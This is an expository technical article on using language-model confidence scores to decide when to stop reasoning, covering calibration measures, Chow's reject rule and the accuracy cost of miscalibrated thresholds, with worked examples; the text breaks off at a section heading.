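# Model confidence as a signal for when to stop reasoning: calibration errors and their cost in accuracy

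## Confidence scores, calibration and the decision to stop

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes many thousands of words of them, before it gives an answer. These models answer better when they can reason for longer, but longer reasoning costs more, and on many questions much of the text comes after the answer has stopped changing. Researchers have therefore proposed methods that stop the reasoning once the model seems sure enough, or give up on a question once success looks unlikely.

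Many of these methods depend on a confidence score, a number they treat as the model's chance of being right. Calibration is the agreement between these scores and how often the model is right. Suppose a method stops whenever the score passes 0.95, but answers with scores that high are right only 80% of the time. The method will then stop at some wrong answers that a little more reasoning would have corrected. If the scores are too low, the model keeps reasoning about questions it has already solved.

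### Token probabilities and reasoning traces

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each position it takes in all the text so far and computes a number $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

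Here $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the few most likely tokens. The software then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. It appends the token to the text and repeats the computation for the next position.

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. Because this product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer, programmers usually work with logarithms. A token's log-probability is 0 when the model is certain of it and more negative the less likely it is. For example, a model might write the answer 109 as three digits, with probabilities 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99. The product is 0.87. The geometric mean, which corrects for length and is calculated by averaging the log-probabilities and exponentiating the result, is 0.96.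 Both are reasonable summaries of the model's confidence, but a threshold of 0.95 would accept the answer based on the geometric mean and reject it based on the product. Neither is by definition the probability that 109 is correct, because a token probability is the probability that a token comes next, given the text before it.

A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, closes it with a special marker, and then writes its response. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) measured trace lengths for four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One of them, Qwen3-32B, averaged 932 tokens on the school arithmetic problems of the GSM8K benchmark and 4,943 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Full reasoning means letting the trace run until the model closes it or reaches a token limit. Researchers use it as the baseline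 for judging methods that stop sooner.

The most obvious reason to stop sooner is to save tokens and time. Liu and Wang found, in earlier work cited by Dong and colleagues, that on mathematics benchmarks the answer a model would give if interrupted typically stops changing after about 60% of its reasoning steps. When Dong and colleagues ran their stopping rules with the smaller Qwen3-8B in a real serving engine, mean response time fell in proportion to the number of tokens generated.

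Stopping early can also improve accuracy, because a model sometimes reaches the right answer and then changes it to a wrong one as it continues reasoning. This benefit is easy to overstate. On mathematics problems with the two Qwen3 models, the trained stopping rule of Dong and colleagues was 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points less accurate than full reasoning, under a setting that tolerated the loss of up to 5% of all questions. The rule lost more questions by stopping too soon than it gained by preventing such changes.

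### Drawing a trial answer partway through

To decide whether to stop, most methods need a trial answer, which is the answer the model would give if it stopped reasoning now. The software copies the trace, inserts the end-of-reasoning marker, adds a short prompt such as "Final answer:", and lets the model complete the line. If reasoning is to continue, the software discards the copy and the model resumes the original trace. The points where the software collects a trial answer are called checkpoints.

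Dong and colleagues give an example from their records. They gave Qwen3-32B a problem about two people, Darrell and Allen, whose ages stand in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162; the model had to work out how old Allen will be in ten years. The ages make up 18 equal parts of 9 years each, so Allen is 99 now and will be 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and the trial answers along the way were these:

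| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

With no reasoning, the model gave Allen's present age, leaving out the ten years. It then gave two answers that match nothing in the problem, reached the right one by token 512, and spent the second half of the trace confirming it. Stopping at token 512 would have halved the tokens used without changing the final answer, but stopping at 256 would have returned the wrong answer, 112.

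The simplest stopping rule based on confidence computes a score $c_k$ at each checkpoint $k$ and ends the reasoning at the first checkpoint where $c_k \geq \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a chosen threshold. If no score reaches the threshold, the trace runs to its end. Some methods also abandon the question if the score falls below a second, lower threshold.

Each trial answer in the example took only four or five tokens. Across the models and benchmarks that Dong and colleagues tested, asking for one at all 14 checkpoints (from 0 to 12,288 tokens) added between 0.8% and 7.2% to the reasoning tokens. The overhead is this small only if the serving software can branch from the computations it has already stored for the trace. Otherwise, the operator has to send the whole trace again for every trial answer, and once more each time the model resumes reasoning. Dong and colleagues price a re-sent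 token at about a quarter of a generated one for an interface without caching. By their cost formula, checking the age problem at every checkpoint and stopping at 768 tokens then costs as much as generating about 1,630 tokens, compared with 1,065 for letting the model finish. With stored computations, the same rule costs the equivalent of 796 generated tokens.

### Five kinds of confidence score

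Most of the scores in use belong to one of these kinds:

- The probability of a trial answer is the product or average of the probabilities that the model gave to the answer's own tokens; a close relative is their entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over alternatives.
- Average token confidence takes a similar average over the tokens of the reasoning trace, either all of it or a recent stretch.
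- A step score comes from a second model, a process reward model (PRM), which someone has trained to read a partial solution and rate each step.
- Stated confidence is a figure or phrase, such as "90%" or "almost certain", that the model writes when asked how sure it is.
- Agreement between trial answers is the share of checkpoints so far that gave the current answer, or the number in a row that did.

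Agreement between trial answers is more a substitute for confidence than a measure of it, and it can be unreliable. In the age problem, the first two trial answers agree, but both are wrong.

These scores do not all estimate the same quantity. The probability of a trial answer, if read as a chance of being right, applies to the answer the model would give now. A step score usually applies to the answer it will eventually reach. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define the success probability of a partial trace as the probability that the model, continuing from that point, will finish with a correct answer. They estimate it by having the model continue from the same point many times and counting how often it finishes correctly. At token 256 of the age problem, the two quantities probably differed widely. The trial answer was 112, so an ideal score for the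 current answer would have been close to zero, but the trace was on its way to 109, so an ideal score for the eventual answer may well have been high. A method that confuses the two will either stop on a wrong answer because the eventual answer is likely to be right, or abandon a promising trace because the current answer is wrong.

### Which models reveal their token probabilities

Only the probability of a trial answer and average token confidence require access to token probabilities. Stated confidence and agreement require only text, and a process reward model (PRM) requires the text of the trace.

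Log-probabilities are now hard to get for anyone outside the companies that build the leading commercial models. *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's developer guide to its newest models, lists them among the features that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not support. The restriction goes back at least to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records as released on September 3 without them. Three models in the GPT-6 family, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, are a partial exception. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only if they set the reasoning effort to "none", which these three models allow. Log-probabilities obtained this way can't be used to decide when to stop reasoning, because the model produces no reasoning trace at that setting.

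Google withdrew token probabilities from its newer Gemini models within about a year of announcing them. Eric Dong announced the feature for Gemini models on the company's cloud platform in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* in July 2025. A developer, J_Kvt, later found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned the probabilities but two newer models did not (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply on Google's developer forum was that 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended.

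Developers can use Anthropic's Claude models through OpenAI's programming library, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for log-probabilities as ignored. This route also doesn't return Claude's reasoning, while Anthropic's own interface offers a summary of it. A customer who sees only a summary cannot cut the reasoning trace at token 512 and ask for an answer, or give a process reward model the actual steps to score.

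The companies can do all of this internally, but outside researchers mostly work with open-weight models. Dong and colleagues chose such models because they needed to record token probabilities. Most of the published evidence on confidence and stopping therefore comes from models such as Qwen3 and the smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, and outsiders can do little to test whether the same numbers hold for the strongest closed models.

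### Calibration

A score is calibrated if, among all the answers that receive a score of $p$, a share $p$ is right:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

If a model's confidence scores are well calibrated, about 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. The score is overconfident if the share of correct answers is lower than the score, and underconfident if it is higher. Calibration has to be measured over a set of questions, because a single right or wrong answer cannot show that a score of 0.7 is mistaken. The result also depends on the questions chosen, so scores that are well calibrated on school arithmetic may be badly calibrated on graduate physics.

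Researchers usually inspect calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0, and plot the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. If the score is calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

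The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ answers in $B$ bins, of which bin $b$ holds $n_b$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(b) - \text{acc}(b)\bigr|$$

where $\text{conf}(b)$ is the average confidence in the bin and $\text{acc}(b)$ the share of right answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 0.95, and 48 of those are right, which is 80%. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.60, and 26 of those are right, which is 65%. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and

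$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$$

The ECE of 0.11 does not show that the model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, because the formula takes absolute values. It understates the error that matters for a rule that stops at 0.9 or above. Such a rule acts only on the first group, where the error is 0.15. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because scores that are too high and too low cancel out within a bin.

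The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Unlike the ECE, it does not normally fall to zero when confidence is perfectly calibrated, because a well-calibrated confidence of 0.7 still differs from an outcome of 0 or 1. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and vagueness, so it is harder to game than the ECE but also harder to interpret.

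### Ranking quality

Whether a score can tell right answers from wrong ones is a separate matter from calibration. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

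An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence score than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, 74 right answers and 26 wrong ones make 1,924 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 672 pairs and ties in 940. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.59.

We can compare the original score with two alternatives on the same 100 questions. The first replaces 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.60 with 0.65, the share of right answers in each group. The second gives every question 0.74, the model's overall accuracy.

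| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.95 and 0.60) | 0.11 | 0.2015 | 0.59 |
| Rescaled (0.80 and 0.65) | 0 | 0.1870 | 0.59 |
| Constant (0.74) | 0 | 0.1924 | 0.50 |

The constant score has a perfect ECE but is useless for choosing which questions to stop on, since any threshold stops on all of them or none. Park and colleagues warn of this weakness in measures that rely on bins. In this example the constant also has a better Brier score than the original, because the original's overconfidence raises its Brier score more than its modest ability to separate the groups lowers it. A low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence that a score is useful for stopping, and it makes sense to ask for the AUROC as well.

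Rescaling repairs the calibration completely and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, whatever it does to calibration. Park and colleagues point out that a PRM used only to pick the best of several candidate solutions therefore does not need calibrated scores. Calibration matters for a stopping rule, because the rule compares the score with a fixed threshold. In the example, an operator who sets the threshold at 0.95, expecting 95% of the accepted answers to be right, gets 80%.

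The operator could discover this by testing the model on enough questions with known answers, and then move the threshold. But no threshold on this score gives 95% accuracy, because only 48 of the model's 60 most confident answers (80%) are correct, and the score does not distinguish them from the 12 wrong ones.

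## What a wrong confidence score costs

### Chow's rule

Engineers studied the choice between answering and holding back long before reasoning models existed. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed classifiers, programs that assign an input such as an image to one of several classes, and allowed them to reject an input instead of classifying it. A person or a slower procedure would then deal with the rejected input. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and a rejection costs $r$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right costs $1-p$ on average, so the classifier should answer when $1-p$ is below $r$, which means when

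$$p > 1 - r$$

If an error is 20 times as bad as a rejection, the threshold is 0.95. Chow proved that no other rule gives a better trade-off between errors and rejections, but the proof requires exact probabilities. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) point this out in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) applies the rule to language models by replacing $p$ with the sum or average of an answer's token log-probabilities.

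In a stopping rule, rejecting the trial answer means letting the model keep reasoning, and $r$ is the penalty for doing so. Chow's proof assumes exact probabilities, which confidence scores rarely are. The rule also assumes that $r$ is the same for every question. This can fail even when the score is perfectly calibrated, because some questions need only a little more reasoning and the model can't solve others however long it runs.

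### From a threshold to a change in accuracy

A stopping rule can change the answer only on questions where it stops early. Let $q$ be the share of questions it stops on, $A_{\text{stop}}$ the accuracy of the trial answers it returns there, and $A_{\text{full}}$ the accuracy that full reasoning would have reached on the same questions. Then

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{rule}} = q\,(A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{stop}})$$

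The confidence score does not appear in this formula. It matters because it determines which questions the rule stops on, and when.

Suppose a model works on 1,000 questions under a rule that stops its reasoning when confidence reaches 0.95. The rule stops it early on 600 of them, each with a reported confidence of 0.95, but only 80% of those answers (480) are right. Full reasoning would have answered 92% of the same questions (552) correctly. Stopping early therefore loses 72 right answers, or 7.2 percentage points of accuracy over all 1,000 questions. An operator who trusted the scores would have expected 570 right answers, 18 more than with full reasoning.

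The accuracy lost to overconfidence depends on how much further reasoning would have helped. If the 600 questions had been so hard that full reasoning reached only 82%, the same confidence scores would have reduced the number of correct answers by 12, or 1.2 points. The calibration error is 15 points in both cases.

The figure of 72 is a net loss, because a rule can also gain questions by stopping before the model talks itself out of a right answer. Dong and colleagues separate the two effects. They define the lost-correct risk $R$ as the share of all questions that full reasoning answers correctly and the stopping rule does not. Questions that both get right cancel out of the difference in accuracy, which leaves

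$$\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{rule}} = R - \Pr(\text{rule right, full reasoning wrong})$$

If full reasoning would have kept all 480 right answers in the example, $R$ is 7.2%. If it would have changed 10 of them to wrong answers, the rule has lost 82 right answers and saved 10, so $R$ is 8.2% and accuracy still falls by 7.2 points. The last term cannot be negative, so accuracy never falls by more than $R$. An operator can therefore limit the fall to five points by keeping $R$ below 5%.

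The gains can be as large as the losses. The table shows Dong and colleagues' results for the simplest rule, which cuts every trace at the same number of tokens. They chose the limit to keep $R$ below 5%. The last column follows from the identity.

| Benchmark and model | Lost-correct risk | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, rule | Questions gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 3.4% | 96.8% | 93.8% | 0.4% |
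| MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3.3% | 60.4% | 58.9% | 1.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 63.0% | 63.7% | 1.7% |

There is little to gain on GSM8K, because the model's final answer is nearly always right. On GPQA-Diamond the gains outweigh the losses, but by less than one question in a test set of 99.

The operator cannot calculate $R$ from the answers users receive, because when the rule stops the model early, the model never produces the full-reasoning answer needed for comparison. To measure $R$, the operator needs a sample of questions with known answers, on which the model runs both with the rule and to the end of its reasoning.

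Calibration error does put a limit on how bad the accepted answers can be. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, prove it for cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes the question to a larger one if its confidence is too low. Let $\epsilon$ be the average gap between score and true accuracy over all questions, which is roughly the ECE with very fine bins. If the system accepts a share $q$ of the answers at threshold $\lambda$, then

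$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid c \geq \lambda) \;\geq\; \lambda - \frac{\epsilon}{q}$$

In the example, if the scores of the other 400 questions are exact, $\epsilon$ is $0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.09$. The bound is then $0.95 - 0.15 = 0.80$, which is exactly the accuracy of the accepted answers. The bound is weak for strict thresholds because $\epsilon$ is divided by $q$. Even with an ECE as low as 0.03, the bound falls to 65% if the rule stops on only 10% of the questions, since all of the error may lie among them.

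### Scores that are too low

Now suppose that the scores are too low. After 2,000 tokens, the model's trial answers to 600 of the 1,000 questions are right 97% of the time but score only 0.80. No score ever reaches 0.95, so every trace runs to its natural end, at 5,000 tokens on average. The rule loses no accuracy, but it uses 1.8 million of the 5 million tokens on questions the model had already answered, plus the tokens for the trial answers. The calibration error in this group is 0.17, so this score has a worse ECE than the overconfident one, although only the overconfident one reduces accuracy.

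Scores that are too low reduce accuracy when the stopping rule can also abandon a question. Suppose the rule does so once the score for the eventual answer falls below 0.2, and 100 traces that each have a 40% chance of ending correctly receive a score of 0.15. The rule abandons all of them and loses about 40 right answers, or four points of accuracy on a set of 1,000 questions. At this lower threshold, overconfidence wastes tokens by continuing traces that are unlikely to end correctly.

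An operator who knows that a score is overconfident can raise the threshold, which protects accuracy but uses more tokens. Dong and colleagues observed this with four rules that each use one signal, such as the probability of the trial answer or its agreement with earlier ones. If a signal sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer, keeping $R$ below 5% requires a strict threshold, which stops few questions early. The best of the four rules, chosen on test questions with known answers, saved fewer tokens than the fixed token limit in 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Part of the shortfall comes from the statistical test, which is harder to pass when it covers four rules. But even when tested alone, the agreement rule saved fewer tokens than the fixed limit in 14 of the 15 combinations.

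### When a miscalibrated score does no harm

Take a perfectly calibrated score and square it. Answers that are right 70% of the time now have a score of 0.49, and the ECE is terrible. If the operator squares the threshold as well, so that 0.95 becomes 0.9025, nothing else changes, because for positive numbers

$$c^2 \geq \lambda^2 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad c \geq \lambda$$

If the threshold is adjusted along with the scores, any distortion that preserves their order leaves the rule stopping on the same questions at the same checkpoints, with the same accuracy and number of tokens. In this case, the harm comes from keeping the threshold at 0.95, because the rule then doesn't stop until the true probability reaches 0.975.

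A threshold uses very little of the information in a probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, where Chow's rule depends only on whether the probability exceeds 0.8. Whether it also exceeds 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference. More generally, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that a score that ranks inputs correctly by risk is enough to build the best possible rule, whether the operator sets a rejection cost, a maximum error rate among accepted answers, or a minimum share of inputs to answer. The ranking alone does not determine where to set the threshold, and finding that point requires questions with known answers.

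Calibration can get too much credit for a system's savings. In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) built a cascade of two language models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, to extract camera settings from photo-search queries. Rescaling the small model's confidence scores cut their ECE from 0.12 to 0.03. The cascade then scored 0.91 on F1, which penalises both missed and spurious extractions, and cost 31% less than the large model alone, which scored 0.932. Kotte concludes that calibration is the part of such a system worth engineering. But the rescaling method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never decreases, so it cannot rank a query above one that had a higher raw score. A well-placed threshold on the raw scores would have sent the same queries to the larger model, apart from ties. The saving must therefore come from how well the scores rank the queries and where the threshold is set.

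*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports the same for image analysis. Temperature scaling, which adjusts the $T$ in the softmax formula to fit labelled examples, improved calibration but not the choice of which pixels to send to a human reviewer. Calibration is compatible with good deferral, because it requires errors to be as frequent as the scores imply, and most of those errors can still occur at low confidence. The paper's claim that the two conflict is therefore too strong.

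### One threshold for different kinds of question

The order-preserving argument fails when different questions have different distortions. Suppose a service receives arithmetic and physics questions. At some checkpoint the arithmetic answers have a score of 0.85 and are right 96% of the time, while the physics answers have a score of 0.95 and are right 80% of the time. A threshold of 0.90 stops reasoning on the physics questions and continues it on the arithmetic, although the arithmetic answers are more accurate. A threshold of 0.85 stops both, and one above 0.95 stops neither. Even if higher scores always mean higher accuracy within each subject, no single threshold can stop the arithmetic and continue the physics. A separate threshold for each subject can do this, for example 0.80 for arithmetic and 0.97 for physics.

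Fumera and colleagues argued that when a classifier's estimated probabilities are too high for one class and too low for another, no value of Chow's threshold gives the right decisions, but a separate threshold for each class can. In their test on images of farmland with five kinds of land cover, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at every rejection rate up to 20%. However, they fitted the thresholds on the test data, which favours five thresholds over one. A reasoning service that used separate thresholds would also have to identify the type of each incoming question.

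The ECE can miss this problem entirely when questions of both kinds fall in the same bin. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, measured the effect on models that choose between given options in a single step, without a reasoning trace. For their smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, fitting a single temperature to all subjects lowered the overall ECE from 1.07% to 0.28%, but raised it from 0.17% to 1.13% on medical questions and from 1.50% to 3.06% on financial questions. The model had been overconfident on general questions, and the correction made it underconfident on the other two subjects.

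The same problem arises when different models share one threshold. Zhang and colleagues therefore calibrate each model in a cascade separately before applying a shared threshold. On the MMLU benchmark of multiple-choice questions, their cascade reached 80.6% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for its larger model alone. A cascade that used the gap between the two most likely options as its confidence score reached 79.8% at almost the same cost. Calibration may not explain all of the 0.8-point difference between the cascades, because Zhang and colleagues' method can also merge the two models' answers.

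Some uses of a confidence score depend on its actual value, not just on how scores are ordered. Chow's formula can set a threshold from costs without any test questions, but only if the score is a true probability. The value also matters to a method that uses a step score to compute how many more solutions to sample, and to a person deciding whether to check an answer. It matters to any rule that subtracts one probability from another, too, because squaring both probabilities keeps their order but changes the difference.

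### Evidence from abstention

Abstention is the simplest setting for testing a confidence score because the system either answers or declines, without reasoning further. Yan and Guo tested models of three sizes on a benchmark of 307,900 decisions. They let each model withhold its least confident answers and plotted the error rate of the remaining answers against the share answered. The area under this curve is small when errors are rare and concentrated at low confidence.

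| Parameters | ECE | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, most confident 80% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 0.27% | 83.1% | 92.5% | 3.40% |
| 2 billion | 0.64% | 84.1% | 93.2% | 3.08% |
| 4 billion | 1.00% | 86.0% | 94.7% | 2.52% |

The model with the worst calibration was the best of the three for deferral by threshold. Its higher accuracy explains part of this, but it still leads after Yan and Guo subtract the area that a perfect ranking with the same accuracy would have, with 1.48% remaining compared with 1.89% for the smallest model. All three ECEs are very low, so the result shows only that small differences in ECE are a poor guide to choosing a model, and an ECE of 15% could still be harmful.

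A confidence score that works well for abstention can still fail as a signal for passing questions on. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read reports of medical trials and judge whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. The model's ECE was 0.017. Keeping only the most confident 80% of its 1,218 test answers reduced the error rate from 7.3% to 2.6%, and the most confident 35% contained no errors.

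Li then sent the least confident answers to Gemma 4 31B, a model almost eight times as large that had no training on this task. With 10% of the questions passed on, accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 92.7% for the small model alone. Li gives no margin of error for this difference. Accuracy fell to 91.7% with 20% passed on and to 87.7% with 50%. The larger model was right on 37 questions that the small one got wrong, but wrong on 100 that the small one got right. The scores correctly identified the doubtful answers, but the larger model was no better at them. Li's figures imply that even among the 243 least confident answers, the small model was right 179 times and the larger one 167 times.

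*Decision models*, which return probabilities for given options instead of text, show the same limit when they check or grade other models' work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that a cascade can beat its expensive grader only on items that the cheap grader gets right and the expensive one gets wrong, and finds few such items. In the cascade tested in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), accuracy on three types of error was highest when the first model passed 20 to 30% of the items to the next model. On another type, passing on any items lowered accuracy.

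### What further reasoning is worth

The right comparison is therefore between the answer the system has and the answer it would get. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove this for cascades, and the argument carries over to reasoning. Let $a$ be the probability that the trial answer is right now, $b$ the probability that the final answer will be right if the model continues, and $\kappa$ the cost of continuing, measured in right answers. The best choice is to continue when

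$$b - a > \kappa$$

Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.05, meaning the remaining tokens are worth a twentieth of a right answer. On one question $a$ is 0.60 and $b$ is 0.62. The model should stop even though it is unsure, because continuing would add only 0.02. On another question $a$ is 0.90 and $b$ is 0.99, so the model should continue, because the gain of 0.09 exceeds $\kappa$. A model that stops only when its confidence reaches 0.80 would choose wrongly on both questions, even if its confidence score equaled $a$ exactly.

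Confidence alone is enough when ranking the questions by $a$ gives the same order as ranking them by $a - b$. The simplest case is a constant $b$. If full reasoning always has a 97% chance of success and the penalty for continuing is 0.02, the model should stop once $a$ reaches 0.95. This is Chow's rule with $r = 1 - b + \kappa = 0.05$. Kotte's cascade came close to this case, since the larger model scored 0.928 on the queries it received and 0.932 on all of them. For constant $b$, Zhang and colleagues prove that the average calibration error $\epsilon$ is also the most a threshold can lose compared with the best possible decisions.

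Jitkrittum and colleagues describe situations in which confidence fails. In one, the second model is a specialist that is excellent on some inputs and poor on the rest. In another, some of the reference answers are wrong, so confidence stays low and more computation can't help. Reasoning models have a similar problem with questions that are ambiguous or too hard for them. Their confidence may never reach the threshold for stopping, in which case they use the most tokens on the questions where extra tokens help least.

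Even after full reasoning, the four models that Dong and colleagues tested gave wrong answers to between 18% and 41% of the questions on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The researchers therefore trained their stopping rule to predict whether stopping is safe, meaning that the trial answer is right or that full reasoning would be wrong anyway. They compared it with the same rule trained to predict whether the trial answer is right. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MMLU-Pro and $R$ held below 5%, predicting safety saved 23.9% of the tokens, while predicting correctness saved 7.6%. However, predicting correctness saved more in 3 of the 15 combinations.

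Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, apply the same idea to a cascade of two LLaMA-2 models. Their system passes a question to the large model when it predicts that the small model is wrong and the large one would be right, which reduced the number of questions passed on by up to 42.5%. Some of the improvement comes from a better confidence score for the small model, derived from its internal layers.

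Nobody can observe $b$ while the model is still reasoning. Continuing each trace many times, as Park and colleagues do to measure its success probability, would use far more tokens than stopping could save. A practical rule therefore has to predict $b$ from recorded traces, and that prediction can also be miscalibrated.

### Checking the score many times

A calibrated score can also mislead because a stopping rule checks it repeatedly and acts on the first high value. Suppose the trial answer to a question is wrong at 20 checkpoints in a row, and at each one there is a 3% chance that the score passes the threshold anyway. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one false high is

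$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{20} = 0.46$$

The rule has a 46% chance of stopping on a wrong answer, although the score is misleading only 3% of the time.

Standard measures of calibration and ranking do not reveal this. Imagine 1,000 questions. On 500 of them, the trial answer is right from the start and always scores 0.97. On the other 500, it is wrong at all 20 checkpoints, and full reasoning corrects it only at the end. These wrong answers score 0, except that at each checkpoint a random 3% of them, about 15, score 0.97. At every checkpoint, then, about 515 answers score 0.97, and 500 of them, or 97%, are right. The score is almost perfectly calibrated at each checkpoint, and its AUROC is 0.985.

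A rule with a threshold of 0.95 stops on all 500 right answers at the first checkpoint, along with 15 wrong ones. After that, only questions with wrong trial answers are still running, so every later score of 0.97 is given to a wrong answer. By the last checkpoint, the rule has stopped on about 228 wrong answers. Only 69% of the answers it accepted are right, and the lost-correct risk is nearly 23%. The scores were calibrated over all questions, but not over those the rule left running.

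Correlation between the checkpoints reduces the effect. If the same 15 questions had a false high every time, the rule would stop wrongly on only those 15, and 97% of the accepted answers would be right. If the 20 checkpoints behaved like five independent groups of four, the chance of a false high on a question would be 14%, and 88% of the accepted answers would be right. Real traces probably lie between full correlation and full independence, because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their text. Adding checkpoints close together should therefore do less harm than the formula suggests.

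Correlated errors are harder to filter out. Waiting for two high scores in a row would reduce the 46% to less than 2% if errors at different checkpoints were independent, but it would not help when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer with the same high confidence.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) measured a related effect in which the repeated chances come from many candidate answers instead of many checkpoints. The threshold was supposed to keep the error rate among accepted answers at 5%. When the system picked the best of 32 candidates, a 4-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 10.05%. In a test with 256 candidates, the rate was 12.9%. The 32-candidate test used unfamiliar datasets, which may explain part of the excess. Thresholds certified for the whole selection procedure brought the error rate below 5% in both tests.

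The same remedy works for stopping rules, and it is usually better than checking less often. Dong and colleagues choose their threshold by running the rule with all its checkpoints on questions with known answers, so the count of lost questions already includes those lost to false highs. Under the same 5% limit on $R$, their trained rule saved 50.6% of the tokens on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B when it had 14 checkpoints, and 23.7% when it had two.

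## Why token probabilities drift away from correctness

Scores computed from token probabilities can be misleading because ordinary training never requires a model to estimate the chance that its answer is right. The probabilities instead come to reflect whatever the training rewards. An operator can move a threshold to compensate for a misleading score without knowing why it is misleading.

### What pretraining rewards

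Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a text of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

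Suppose the training text contains the same question many times, followed by answer A in 60% of cases and answer B in 40%. If the model gives A the probability $p$, its average loss is

$$-0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.6$. As Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) explain in *Know When You're Wrong*, minimising this loss makes a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data.

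A model trained to predict text learns how often an answer appears, which can differ from how likely it is to be true. If a popular misconception makes up 60% of the answers to a question in the training text, the model will give that false answer a probability of 0.6, and more training on the same text will not lower it. For a similar reason, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

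On ordinary exam questions, token probabilities match correctness much more closely, because the text that follows such a question is usually the correct answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and found an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.04 and 0.10, using the probabilities of the answer letters.

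### One meaning, several wordings

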